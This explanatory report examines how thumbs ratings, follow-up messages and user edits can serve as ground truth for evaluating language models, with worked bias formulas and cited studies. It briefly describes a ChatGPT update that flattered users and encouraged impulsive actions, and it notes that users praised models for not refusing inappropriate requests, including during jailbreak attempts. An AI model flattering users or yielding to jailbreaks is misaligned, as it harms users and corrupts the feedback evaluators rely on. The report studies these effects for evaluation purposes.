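# User feedback as ground truth for evaluating large language models: ratings, follow-up behaviour and edits

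## What user feedback is and what it is asked to prove

In the evaluation of large language models, user feedback is the evidence people leave about a model's responses while using it for their own purposes. Some of it is deliberate, such as a click on a thumbs-down button. Much of it is a by-product of use, as when a user rephrases a question, copies an answer into a document, or rewrites half a draft before sending it. Developers use this evidence to compare versions of a model, find failures and check their automatic scores. It is appealing because it comes from real users with real tasks, but few of them set out to evaluate anything, so whoever uses the feedback has to decide what each click, follow-up or edit is evidence of.

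### How developers evaluate a deployed model

Developers usually evaluate a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the development team use, in several ways at once. An offline test set is a fixed collection of inputs, with criteria or reference answers, on which the developer runs a new version before users see it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the basic procedure as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to the output. Ordinary code can grade checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. For open-ended writing, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. LLM judges are fast, but Anthropic advises teams to compare the judges' verdicts closely with those of human experts. Calibration means adjusting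 an automatic score so that it matches a trusted label on average.

In expert review, people who know the subject check the responses, such as lawyers checking legal answers. If they label responses drawn at random from all traffic, whether or not users reacted to them, the review is a random audit. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the new or old version and compares what the two groups do. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Feedback can also enter training through a reward model, which learns to predict a label such as a thumbs-up. Training can then push the chatbot towards responses with high predicted scores.

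User feedback was the most common of these methods in a small interview study from early 2025. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026, *Results-Actionability Gap*) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with domain experts, 13 ran some kind of automated test, and only three used LLM judges. But several interviewees doubted that thumbs and stars were much use. One who worked on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many specific errors a legal answer contains.

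### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate evaluation by the user. Implicit feedback is evidence of quality inferred from what the user does for another purpose. The distinction comes from research on search engines and other information systems, where Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* describes a trade-off that still holds for chatbots. Explicit feedback is hard to collect because it takes effort, often for no obvious return. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user and accumulates in large quantities, but behaviour may not match intention, as when a page stays open while nobody reads it.

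The usual signals from a language model product fit the scheme as follows.

| Signal | Kind | Common reading | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or star rating | Explicit | The user liked or disliked the response | The user disliked a refusal that was appropriate |
| Emoji reaction | Explicit | The user liked the response | The user was ending a chat on a warm note |
| Follow-up message | Implicit | A complaint means a fault, thanks mean success | The user changed their mind about what they wanted |
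| Regeneration (asking for another attempt) | Implicit | The response was poor | The user wanted several versions to choose from |
| Acceptance (copying, inserting or sending the text) | Implicit | The response was good enough to use | The user did not read it closely |
| Post-edit (the text after the user's revision) | Implicit | The words that changed were wrong | The user knew something the model did not |

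In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chatbot on heart-emoji reactions, which they call implicit signals. This report counts emoji reactions as explicit, because a user who holds down a finger on a message and picks a heart is plainly judging it.

Follow-up messages are harder to classify as explicit or implicit, because a user who writes "no, the other invoice" does intend the model to notice. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar intention among 34 users of Chinese social media apps, who skipped posts quickly or clicked on them to teach the recommendation algorithm what to show next. The paper calls this intentional implicit feedback. In a chat, though, the user normally makes the correction to get the right invoice, not to evaluate the model, so follow-up feedback belongs with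 the implicit kind.

Feedback also overlaps with instruction. *Feedback by Design* (2026) separates prompts, which are meant to prevent errors before the model acts, from feedback, which evaluates a response afterwards. A message such as "Make it shorter" both criticises the last response and instructs the model on the next one. Evaluation uses the judgement of the earlier response, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) divides into praise and four kinds of complaint. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and explain how to fix it, or ask for information that the response left out. Under this scheme, a message that only continues the conversation is not feedback.

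### From search clicks to chatbots

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested the assumption that clicks, which search engines could easily log, identified relevant results. At Cornell University, the researchers tracked students' eye movements as the students used Google to answer ten questions, and separately asked five judges to rank the same results by how promising they looked. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. For some participants in a second round, the researchers secretly reversed Google's ranking. The average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so users did respond to relevance. But if they had kept clicking the same pages in a reversed list of ten, the average would have been above 8. Clicks were therefore informative but biased towards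 whatever Google had put on top. They worked better as comparisons between a clicked result and others that the user had passed over.

Recommender systems added the problem of silence. Netflix collected star ratings and TiVo had thumbs buttons, but Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, had only viewing records from which to recommend television shows. Someone who has never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Their solution was to keep preference and confidence apart. For each viewer and show, let *r* be the number of times the viewer watched the show through. The preference is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that preference is

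*c* = 1 + α*r*

where α is a constant that they set to 40. A show watched once from start to finish therefore counts as liked with a weight of 41, while an unwatched show counts as no preference with a weight of only 1. The model still learns from silence, but each silent case moves it very little.

The idea that corrections can measure quality comes from machine translation, where researchers were counting the keystrokes needed to repair a translation as early as 1994. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) had annotators edit a system's output until it was fluent and meant the same as existing human translations, then divided the number of edits by the average length of those translations. They coached the annotators to change as little as possible, because an uncoached editor could paste in one of the human translations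 and make the system look much worse than it was. People tidying up a draft at work get no such coaching, so their edits look like the translation data but lack the control that made those data interpretable.

Chatbots recorded all of these signals in one log. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They labelled messages as good by criteria such as whether the user replied at all or replied with at least 20 words, and trained a classifier to predict the label. They then used the classifier to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. When they selected for long user replies, human raters preferred the responses to the original model's by 12 percentage points. Selecting for any reply at all, which a provocative message can also get, brought no improvement and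 raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%.

### Ground truth, and for which claim

Ground truth is a label that other measurements are checked against. In the Cornell study, the researchers treated the judges' orderings as ground truth and measured how well the clicks agreed with them. When two judges each preferred one of two results, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time. So a label does not need to be perfect to serve as ground truth, but it does need to be more trustworthy than the thing it checks, on the point being checked. A label used as ground truth in one test can also be what is checked in another. For example, a developer might test an LLM judge against thumbs ratings, then test the thumbs ratings against expert review.

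Loose use of the term "ground truth" causes confusion. Anthropic's guide says that monitoring live traffic provides ground truth on how agents perform, and a few lines later lists a lack of ground truth for grading among the method's weaknesses. Both statements are right, because logs record what users asked and what the system did, but not whether it was the right thing to do.

Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish the construct, the quality someone wants to know about, from the measurement used for it. "Helpfulness" might be measured by a completion rate, a satisfaction score or an expert's rating, and each captures something different. For user feedback, at least four constructs need to be distinguished.

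Satisfaction is how good the user felt the response was when judging it. The user is the natural authority on this, and an honest thumbs-up is about the most direct evidence available, at least for the self-selected users who click. Han and colleagues treat the heart reactions they use as a practical proxy for satisfaction and expressly do not claim that they are ground truth.

Task success is whether the response was correct or achieved the user's goal, as checked by something other than the user's impression. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A traveller could thank the agent and later learn at the airport that there is no reservation. How often satisfaction and success differ in practice has to be measured.

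A user's preference can look like a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The objection is good ground truth for what this user wants, but it does not show that the recipe was bad, and a developer would be wrong to add "pasta recipes must be vegan" to a test set. The researchers had a language model sort complaints and corrections from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that about half of such feedback does not generalise.

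Lasting benefit is whether the response left the user better off later on, including in ways the user could not judge at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI started to withdraw it within days of release. A thumbs rating made on the spot could not have shown whether such a model was good for people. Return visits provide later evidence than ratings do. Han and colleagues found that when the share of messages users gave hearts to on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. But retention is better evidence of habit than of benefit, because people also return to things that do them no good.

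### A draft with the wrong date

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an AI assistant to draft a reply to a customer who wants to know when a replacement kettle will arrive. The draft gives the delivery date as 12 June. The employee changes this to 19 June and sends the email without rating the draft.

The employee left no explicit feedback, and may have been pleased, annoyed or unaware of the buttons. How a developer codes missing feedback matters. When Han and colleagues trained their reward model, they gave a label of 0 to every response without a heart. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a 0 in their data mostly means that nobody reacted.

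The employee also sent no follow-up message, because the job was done. The simplest rule that Pang and colleagues tried treats a message as bad if it gets no reply, so it would count this draft as a failure. That rule makes more sense for social chat, where the aim is to keep talking, than for office work.

Measuring acceptance leads to the opposite conclusion, because the employee sent the email. A count of sent drafts would treat this one the same as a draft that needed no changes.

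Only the post-edit shows that the date was changed. Changing one number in an eighty-word email barely affects edit distance (a count of how much text changed), yet without that change the customer would have waited in on the wrong day. The post-edit also doesn't show why the employee changed the date. The assistant may have misread the order record, the record may have been out of date and the employee had just spoken to the warehouse, or the employee may always add a week to be safe. The edited text is identical in all three cases, but the model made an error only in the first.

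To establish task success, someone would have to check the delivery record the assistant was given. To identify a personal preference, a developer would need to see whether the extra week recurs in more of this employee's emails. To learn whether the employee was satisfied, someone would have to ask. To show lasting benefit, a developer would have to find out weeks later whether the customer had to write again and whether the employee was still checking the dates.

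## Thumbs ratings and the minority of users who give them

The employee who corrected the kettle email never used the rating buttons, and most users of most products don't use them either. A developer who wants to know how many responses satisfied people therefore has ratings for only a small part of the traffic, and the users decided which part. Self-selection is the distortion that arises because users who give feedback differ from those who do not. It can make the percentage on a dashboard much higher or lower than satisfaction across all users.

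### From a response to a dashboard

The product shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. A user who has read some or all of the response and formed an opinion can record it only if they know the buttons exist, and will do so only if they think a click is worth the interruption. If they click, the product stores an identifier for the response and a label, usually 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down. Otherwise, it stores no label. At the end of the month, someone calculates a rate from the counts and puts it on a dashboard.

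The result depends heavily on which counts are divided. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues give figures for a question-answering chatbot at Amazon from two months, between which Amazon updated the model. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,413 | 6,616 |
| Thumbs-up | 10 | 31 |
| Thumbs-down | 48 | 181 |
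| Share of questions with a rating | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 17% | 15% |
| Thumbs-down as a share of questions | 3.4% | 2.7% |

The ratings are weak evidence of either a decline or an improvement. Thumbs-up fell as a share of ratings, but February had only 58 ratings, so a 95% confidence interval for its 17% thumbs-up share runs from about 10% to 29%. Thumbs-down fell as a share of questions, but that may only mean that people were rating less.

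### The rating-rate formula

Let *s* be the share of responses that satisfied the user. Let *r*₁ be the probability that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and *r*₀ the probability that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. If nobody presses the wrong button, then

share positive among rated = *s*·*r*₁ / (*s*·*r*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*r*₀)

If 80% of 10,000 responses satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click a rating, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. The dashboard shows 29% positive ratings, even though 80% of the responses satisfied the user. If a designer then moves the thumbs-down button to a less convenient place, and the share of dissatisfied users who click (*r*₀) falls to 8%, the developer receives only 160 thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings rises to 33%, although the model has not changed.

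The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down equals *s*/(1 − *s*) multiplied by *r*₁/*r*₀. To estimate satisfaction from the ratings, a developer therefore needs to know only *k* = *r*₀/*r*₁, which is how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to click than a satisfied one. For Amazon's March ratings, *k* = 1 would mean that 15% of responses satisfied the user. The share would be 46% if *k* were 5, 63% if it were 10, and 84% if it were 30.

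The developer cannot tell from the ratings which of these is right. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as "two equations in three unknowns". The developer has to work out *s*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ from only the number of users who rated and the number of positive ratings.

Without any assumption about *k*, the March counts give only worst-case bounds. If every silent user was dissatisfied, satisfaction was 31 out of 6,616, or about 0.5%. If every silent user was satisfied, it was 6,435 out of 6,616, or about 97%. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires information from outside the ratings. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of responses without a rating, so ten times as much traffic at the same rating rate would not narrow them.

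### Who clicks, and why most do not

Some other products receive ratings even less often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a coding assistant inside Google, and they attribute this to developers' unwillingness to interrupt their work. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found ratings on under 2% of reports from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research. Meta's heart reactions appeared on about 0.1% of messages.

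The share of ratings that are positive varies much more. Most ratings of Amazon's chatbot were negative, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that 79.8% were positive. This fivefold difference in positive ratings doesn't establish a fivefold difference in satisfaction, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. If satisfied Claude users were twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, true satisfaction was about 66%. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely, it was about 92%.

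Trends over time have the same weakness. The share of positive ratings for Claude rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while software development became a smaller part of the rated conversations. The models may well have improved, but Sharma and colleagues warn that changes in who gives ratings could also explain trends in these data.

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 78 had never given feedback through the interface. Of these, 27 did not know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would do no good. The difference between the last two groups fits the idea that satisfied users are more likely to stay silent, but the numbers are small and the sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general.

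The same survey found that daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, though the association was weak. Age and gender had no statistically significant association with thumbs use. So a developer who reweights ratings to match the age and gender of all users may be correcting for the wrong characteristics.

A missing rating can also suggest dissatisfaction, as it does on eBay, according to research cited in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023). Dividing a seller's positive ratings by all their sales measures quality better than dividing by the number of ratings. Missing ratings have to be interpreted separately for each product, because no general rule applies to all of them.

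Someone who found an answer merely adequate has little reason to rate it, so ratings come disproportionately from people who were delighted or annoyed. The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana feedback analysis* shows this pattern for the state's public information chatbot, with 24% of ratings "very positive", 30% "very negative" and only 13% neutral. This is weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot that either finds the right page or fails completely would get polarised ratings even if everyone responded. But if extreme opinions do dominate, a developer could turn thousands of mediocre answers into decent ones and see hardly any change in the ratings.

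A few people can also supply many of the ratings. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a 2023 paper on Meta's social chatbot BlenderBot, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs rating. Most dashboards count ratings rather than the users who gave them. If one enthusiastic user had added 20 thumbs-up to Amazon's March total, the positive share would have risen from 15% to 22%. Counting each user once, or capping the number of ratings per user, reduces this distortion.

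### What the buttons do to the ratings

The music app Piki plays 30-second clips, and users have to choose dislike, like or super-like before they can hear the next one. In February 2021, the app began unlocking the dislike button after 3 seconds, like after 6 and super-like after 12. Shahout and colleagues compared ratings from the six months on either side of the change. Users became more negative, and people who had been liking every song stopped doing so. Because nobody can skip the rating, differences in who chooses to rate cannot explain these results.

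In the randomised trial that followed, groups of users waited 3, 6 or 9 seconds for the like button, while the other two delays stayed the same. The share of likes fell as the wait increased. Users who had waited nine seconds were more willing to wait another three and give a super-like instead. On a chatbot, where rating is voluntary, changing the buttons can change who clicks as well as what they choose.

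The Piki data also show how much a rating depends on the person giving it. Shahout and colleagues related each rating to the averages of the user's other ratings and the song's other ratings. The association with the user's average was about four times as strong as the association with the song's before the delays, and about 2.4 times as strong afterwards. Taste in music is personal, so the gap may be smaller for factual answers. Still, a chatbot rated by a few hundred people could look better or worse depending on how many generous raters used it that month.

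### Misuse, and clicks with no clear target

Some ratings are not evaluations. The State of Indiana counted 86 legitimate entries and about eight spam or junk ones, which included gibberish, tests and attempts to plant instructions for an AI system. Its rating counts add up to 94, so the percentages above apparently include the junk. Meta's researchers classed BlenderBot conversations as adversarial and separated them from the rest if more than 5% of the messages had been flagged. This catches people who abuse the chatbot, but it would miss someone who politely clicks thumbs-up on bad answers.

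Even an honest thumbs-down doesn't show what the user disliked. BlenderBot users were asked why they gave one. Nearly half of the thumbs-down were for nonsensical messages and almost two-fifths for off-topic ones, while few were for inappropriate content. These problems need different fixes, but they look the same in a product that stores only a 0.

A rating may also be attached to the wrong message. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that lets people rate a whole conversation in a pop-up window or, in one chat interface, rate each response separately. Most products offer only one of these. A user who clicks thumbs-down under the last message of a long chat may be objecting to that message or to a mistake five messages earlier that they have just noticed. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users could not change a rating after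 submitting it, even if they later found an error in an answer they had approved.

### Weighting by the propensity to rate

Propensity weighting is meant to correct for self-selection by giving more weight to ratings from groups that seldom rate. If users rate 5% of answers about billing and 1% of answers about code, each billing rating stands for 20 answers and each code rating for 100. The two topics then count in proportion to their traffic.

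This works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to click. Otherwise the bias remains. Suppose the 10,000 responses in the earlier example all concern one topic. Each of the 280 ratings then gets the same weight, about 36, so the weighted result is still 29%. Adding the user's device or length of service to the model doesn't solve this, because clicking depends on satisfaction, which nobody recorded for the users who didn't click.

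Morandi and Viswanathan measured the problem in a simulation using a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They labelled answers with scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good, about 62% of the total, and hid the labels. They then simulated users who rated some topics more than others and were up to ten times more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. In the simulation, 26% of the ratings were positive, and weighting by topic raised this share only to 38%.

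A statistical model did better. It started by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that *k* is around 2.5, but allowed both to vary. Its estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72% that contained the true value. The 7% assumption gave the model an advantage, because it was the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' rating rate. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate, the model was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5.

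For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting *k* to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, which is correct if half of all responses are satisfactory. But putting that *k* back into the formula gives *s* = 50% whatever the counts are. They deny that this is circular, arguing that the assumptions are loose enough to cover any plausible level of quality. That seems a fair defence of a wide interval, but not of the central estimate. The method looks more useful for tracking change, since a developer can set *k* once and keep it while the buttons stay the same. It also assumes honest ratings, so a coordinated campaign could skew its estimates.

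A random audit makes it possible to estimate *k* instead of assuming it, and the BlenderBot data allow a rough estimate. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so 54% of ratings were positive. Crowdworkers, voting in groups of three, judged 82.5% of a sample of unrated messages to be good. If their verdicts matched what users felt, about 3% of good messages received a thumbs-up and about 13% of bad ones a thumbs-down, which makes *k* roughly 4. That assumption is doubtful, because the crowdworkers were reading other people's conversations and sometimes disagreed with the thumbs that users had given.

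### Asking a random sample

A developer can also choose responses at random and ask users to rate them, instead of waiting for volunteers. Suppose the developer requests ratings for 1,000 responses and gets 400 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, while users ignore the other 500 requests. Leaving sampling error aside, satisfaction must lie between 40% and 90%. That range is wide, but far narrower than the one for Amazon's chatbot. To narrow it further, the developer has to assume that the users who ignored the request were much like those who answered.

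Expecting even half of users to give a rating may be optimistic. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems, users scored fewer than half of conversations and left the rest without giving a score, according to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020). Users also gave good scores to some plainly bad dialogues.

Asking users for a rating may also change the rating they give. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' explicit ratings with the sentiment of what they told an automated interviewer about the same models. Users were much more lenient in their ratings, and the two measures correlated only weakly. Prompting for ratings can therefore reduce self-selection while making the model look better than users' own descriptions would. Developers should report prompted and volunteered ratings separately, because starting to ask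 for ratings will by itself change the share that are positive.

### Comparing versions under the same interface

Often a developer only needs to know whether a new version is better than the old one. This is easier, because *k* cancels out if it is the same for both versions. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down then changes by the same factor as the odds of satisfaction. In the earlier example, the ratio rose from 0.4 to 0.5, a factor of 1.25, because a button had moved. If the buttons had stayed in place and the developer had changed the model instead, the same rise would mean that the odds of satisfaction had gone from 4 to 5, which is a rise from 80% of users satisfied to 83%.

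The comparison therefore needs an identical interface, and preferably an A/B test. Amazon's figures come from successive months, so changes in the mix of users or questions could have affected them. Zhao and colleagues supplemented the ratings with a surrogate index, which predicts user feedback from automatic scores.

Even in a randomised test, *k* can change while the design of the buttons stays the same. Longer answers may push the buttons off the screen. Users may also click more often per mistake when a version's mistakes are easier to spot, making it look worse than a version whose mistakes are harder to notice. Developers can look for warning signs, such as a jump in the overall rating rate, but a steady rate does not prove that *k* stayed the same.

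Small samples are a more ordinary problem. With 10,000 responses per version, the example would produce about 280 ratings for the old model and 250 for the new one, and a difference between 29% and 33% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly 1,500 ratings per version. At these rating rates, collecting them would take between 50,000 and 60,000 responses per version, and more if a few heavy raters supply many of the ratings.

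## Signals read from what users say and do next

Asking users for ratings takes their attention, so developers also look for opinions in what users would write anyway. In the Google coding assistant where about 0.6% of turns had a thumbs rating, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of users' messages and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns. This gives about 13 times as many labels, but they are less direct than ratings because a model infers them from words the user wrote for another purpose.

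### From a message to a label

A label inferred from a user's message applies to the response just before it. If a chatbot gives a delivery date and the user replies "that's wrong", the developer's program marks the response as bad. The last response in a conversation never gets a label, because no message follows it.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides follow-up feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint. It takes the kinds of complaint from earlier research on dialogue systems and adds the category of praise. In the invented examples below, an employee has asked when a customer's kettle will arrive. The counts come from real chats that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

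| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Tell me the day the kettle will be delivered." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted the delivery date, not the dispatch date." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Is that for the replacement?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

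The chats were the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. The researcher removed offensive and non-English ones, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback. Corrections are the most informative complaints because they show what the response should have contained. Rephrasing is harder to recognise because the message may contain no criticism, so an annotator has to compare it with the earlier request.

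The researchers prompted Mixtral, a freely available language model, to label the rest of the collection. They described the five patterns, with a short example of each, and instructed the model to quote any user's words that fit a pattern and name the pattern, or to answer that there was no feedback. A script then discarded any answer whose quoted words didn't appear in a user message. This removed invented quotations, but not real ones with the wrong label. The prompt introduced all five patterns, even praise, as responses to errors, which may have made the model more likely to find complaints.

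On the hand-labelled chats, the model flagged 134 cases of feedback, 58 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were correct, was 43%. Its recall, the share of the 101 real cases that it found, was 58%. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. The model did distinguish praise from complaints.

A detector with this many false alarms can hide an improvement. Suppose a developer uses it to compare two versions of a chatbot, and the new version gets half as much real feedback of every kind. The 58 correct reports would fall to 29, but the 76 false alarms might not change, because they come from ordinary messages. The total would fall from 134 to 105, a drop of only 22%.

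### How well people and models agree

Some of these errors are matters of opinion. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on 85% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a second person relabel part of the sample, and the kappa for whether a message contained feedback was 0.65.

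For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers at New York University labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five came from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Two researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories.

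The researchers found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but these shares are too high for LMSYS as a whole because the researchers reused conversations already known to contain feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but the sample was small, and a few long chats could have supplied many of the later messages.

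A definition of feedback that covers 85 of 86 messages must include much of the ordinary exchange involved in completing a task. Nam and colleagues found sentiment in only 8% of turns because sentiment is a narrower category. A developer who reports that "users gave feedback on most responses" therefore needs to say which definition they used, since a request for one more detail is very different evidence from an angry complaint.

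Automatic detection was poor on these fully labelled conversations. With a new prompt that included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini achieved a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. Judging from the error counts, about two-thirds of the messages in the test contained feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have given a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. The same model found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts of two user messages and the response between them, so long conversations seem to be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better, although they can't settle the cases on which careful human readers disagree.

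### A complaint or a new request

Readers disagree about how to classify follow-up messages, as one of Mixtral's supposed errors shows. A user told a chatbot they were interested in how it worked, and it gave a general description. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that many such cases are debatable.

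*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot, and treats the message as a sign that the plot fell short. That seems right, because most people expect a plot to have labelled axes. If the user had instead asked for green bars, the first plot would not have been at fault for having blue ones. One way to decide is to check whether the original request, together with everything else the model had been given, already called for what the user now wants. If it did, the follow-up is evidence of a fault. If not, it is a new request, and counting it as a complaint would penalise the chatbot for not guessing what the user would want next.

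Some messages contain both praise and criticism. One WildChat or LMSYS user wrote that the answer was good and asked the model to continue from step 17. The user was praising the content but also pointing out that it was unfinished. The New York researchers gave each message a single label, which makes counting easier but leaves out either the praise or the criticism.

Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment classifier often mislabelled follow-ups to coding assistants as negative when the messages consisted mainly of a pasted error message. They added a step that separates the developer's own words from the pasted log and classifies only those words. With that step, the classifier agreed with human reviewers on 75% of a sample of turns. Its labels also had a statistically significant association with thumbs ratings, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral sentiment label.

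### Does the next message show what the user felt?

Human annotators can agree that a message sounds dissatisfied and still be wrong about whether its writer was dissatisfied. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the users' own reports, which are a better reference for satisfaction. They collected 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a response. The researchers tested how well various models could identify these messages.

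Each model's score was the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it goes from flagging only the messages it rates most likely to show dissatisfaction to flagging all of them. Random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The best result was about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it was given only the user's message, but 20% when it was also given the response the user was reacting to. The drop apparently occurred because it misclassified changes of subject as dissatisfaction. In one case, a satisfied user had moved on by pasting in an unrelated line of code.

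A small model trained on the users' messages scored 33.1%, while the same model trained only on the chatbot's responses scored 32.0%. For this model, the users' messages added almost no useful information beyond what was in the responses. These scores are uncertain because there were so few conversations. A larger training set might help, but no detector can find annoyance that users never put into words.

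Comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones was more promising. One method, which flags unusual-looking messages, improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also used the user's previous message. The improvement was largest for short messages. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, then replied to the chatbot's draft with only "SHORTER". That word is unremarkable by itself, but it looks more like impatience from someone who had just written a full request.

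### Praise for the wrong thing

Praise is rare and usually easy to recognise, but it can be a misleading signal of quality. The New York researchers compared prompts that led to praise with prompts that led to complaints and with randomly chosen ones, taking 1,000 of each from both LMSYS and WildChat. An automatic toxicity scorer rated the prompts that led to praise as slightly more toxic on average than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users praised the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised responses came from attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

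The size of this effect is uncertain because an automatic detector sorted the prompts into groups. In the test on whole conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. The examples that the researchers read are more convincing than the averages. They show that even sincere thanks are not reliable evidence of a good response, since the user may be pleased because a safeguard failed.

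Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in each group, and the share was about the same whether users had praised the response, complained about it or done neither. Most complaints in these logs were therefore about something other than the model declining to help.

### OpenAI's Interaction Quality classifier

The largest published use of follow-up messages comes from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. They used GPT-5 to classify each interaction as good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. For context, the model received up to ten messages before the sampled one and the two after it. To protect privacy, none of the researchers read the conversations.

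Excluding unknowns, the share of interactions that were good rose from about 75% in late 2024 to more than 80% by July 2025. Like the share of thumbs-up ratings, this figure depends on how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users express themselves, so the rise shows an improvement only if those habits stayed the same.

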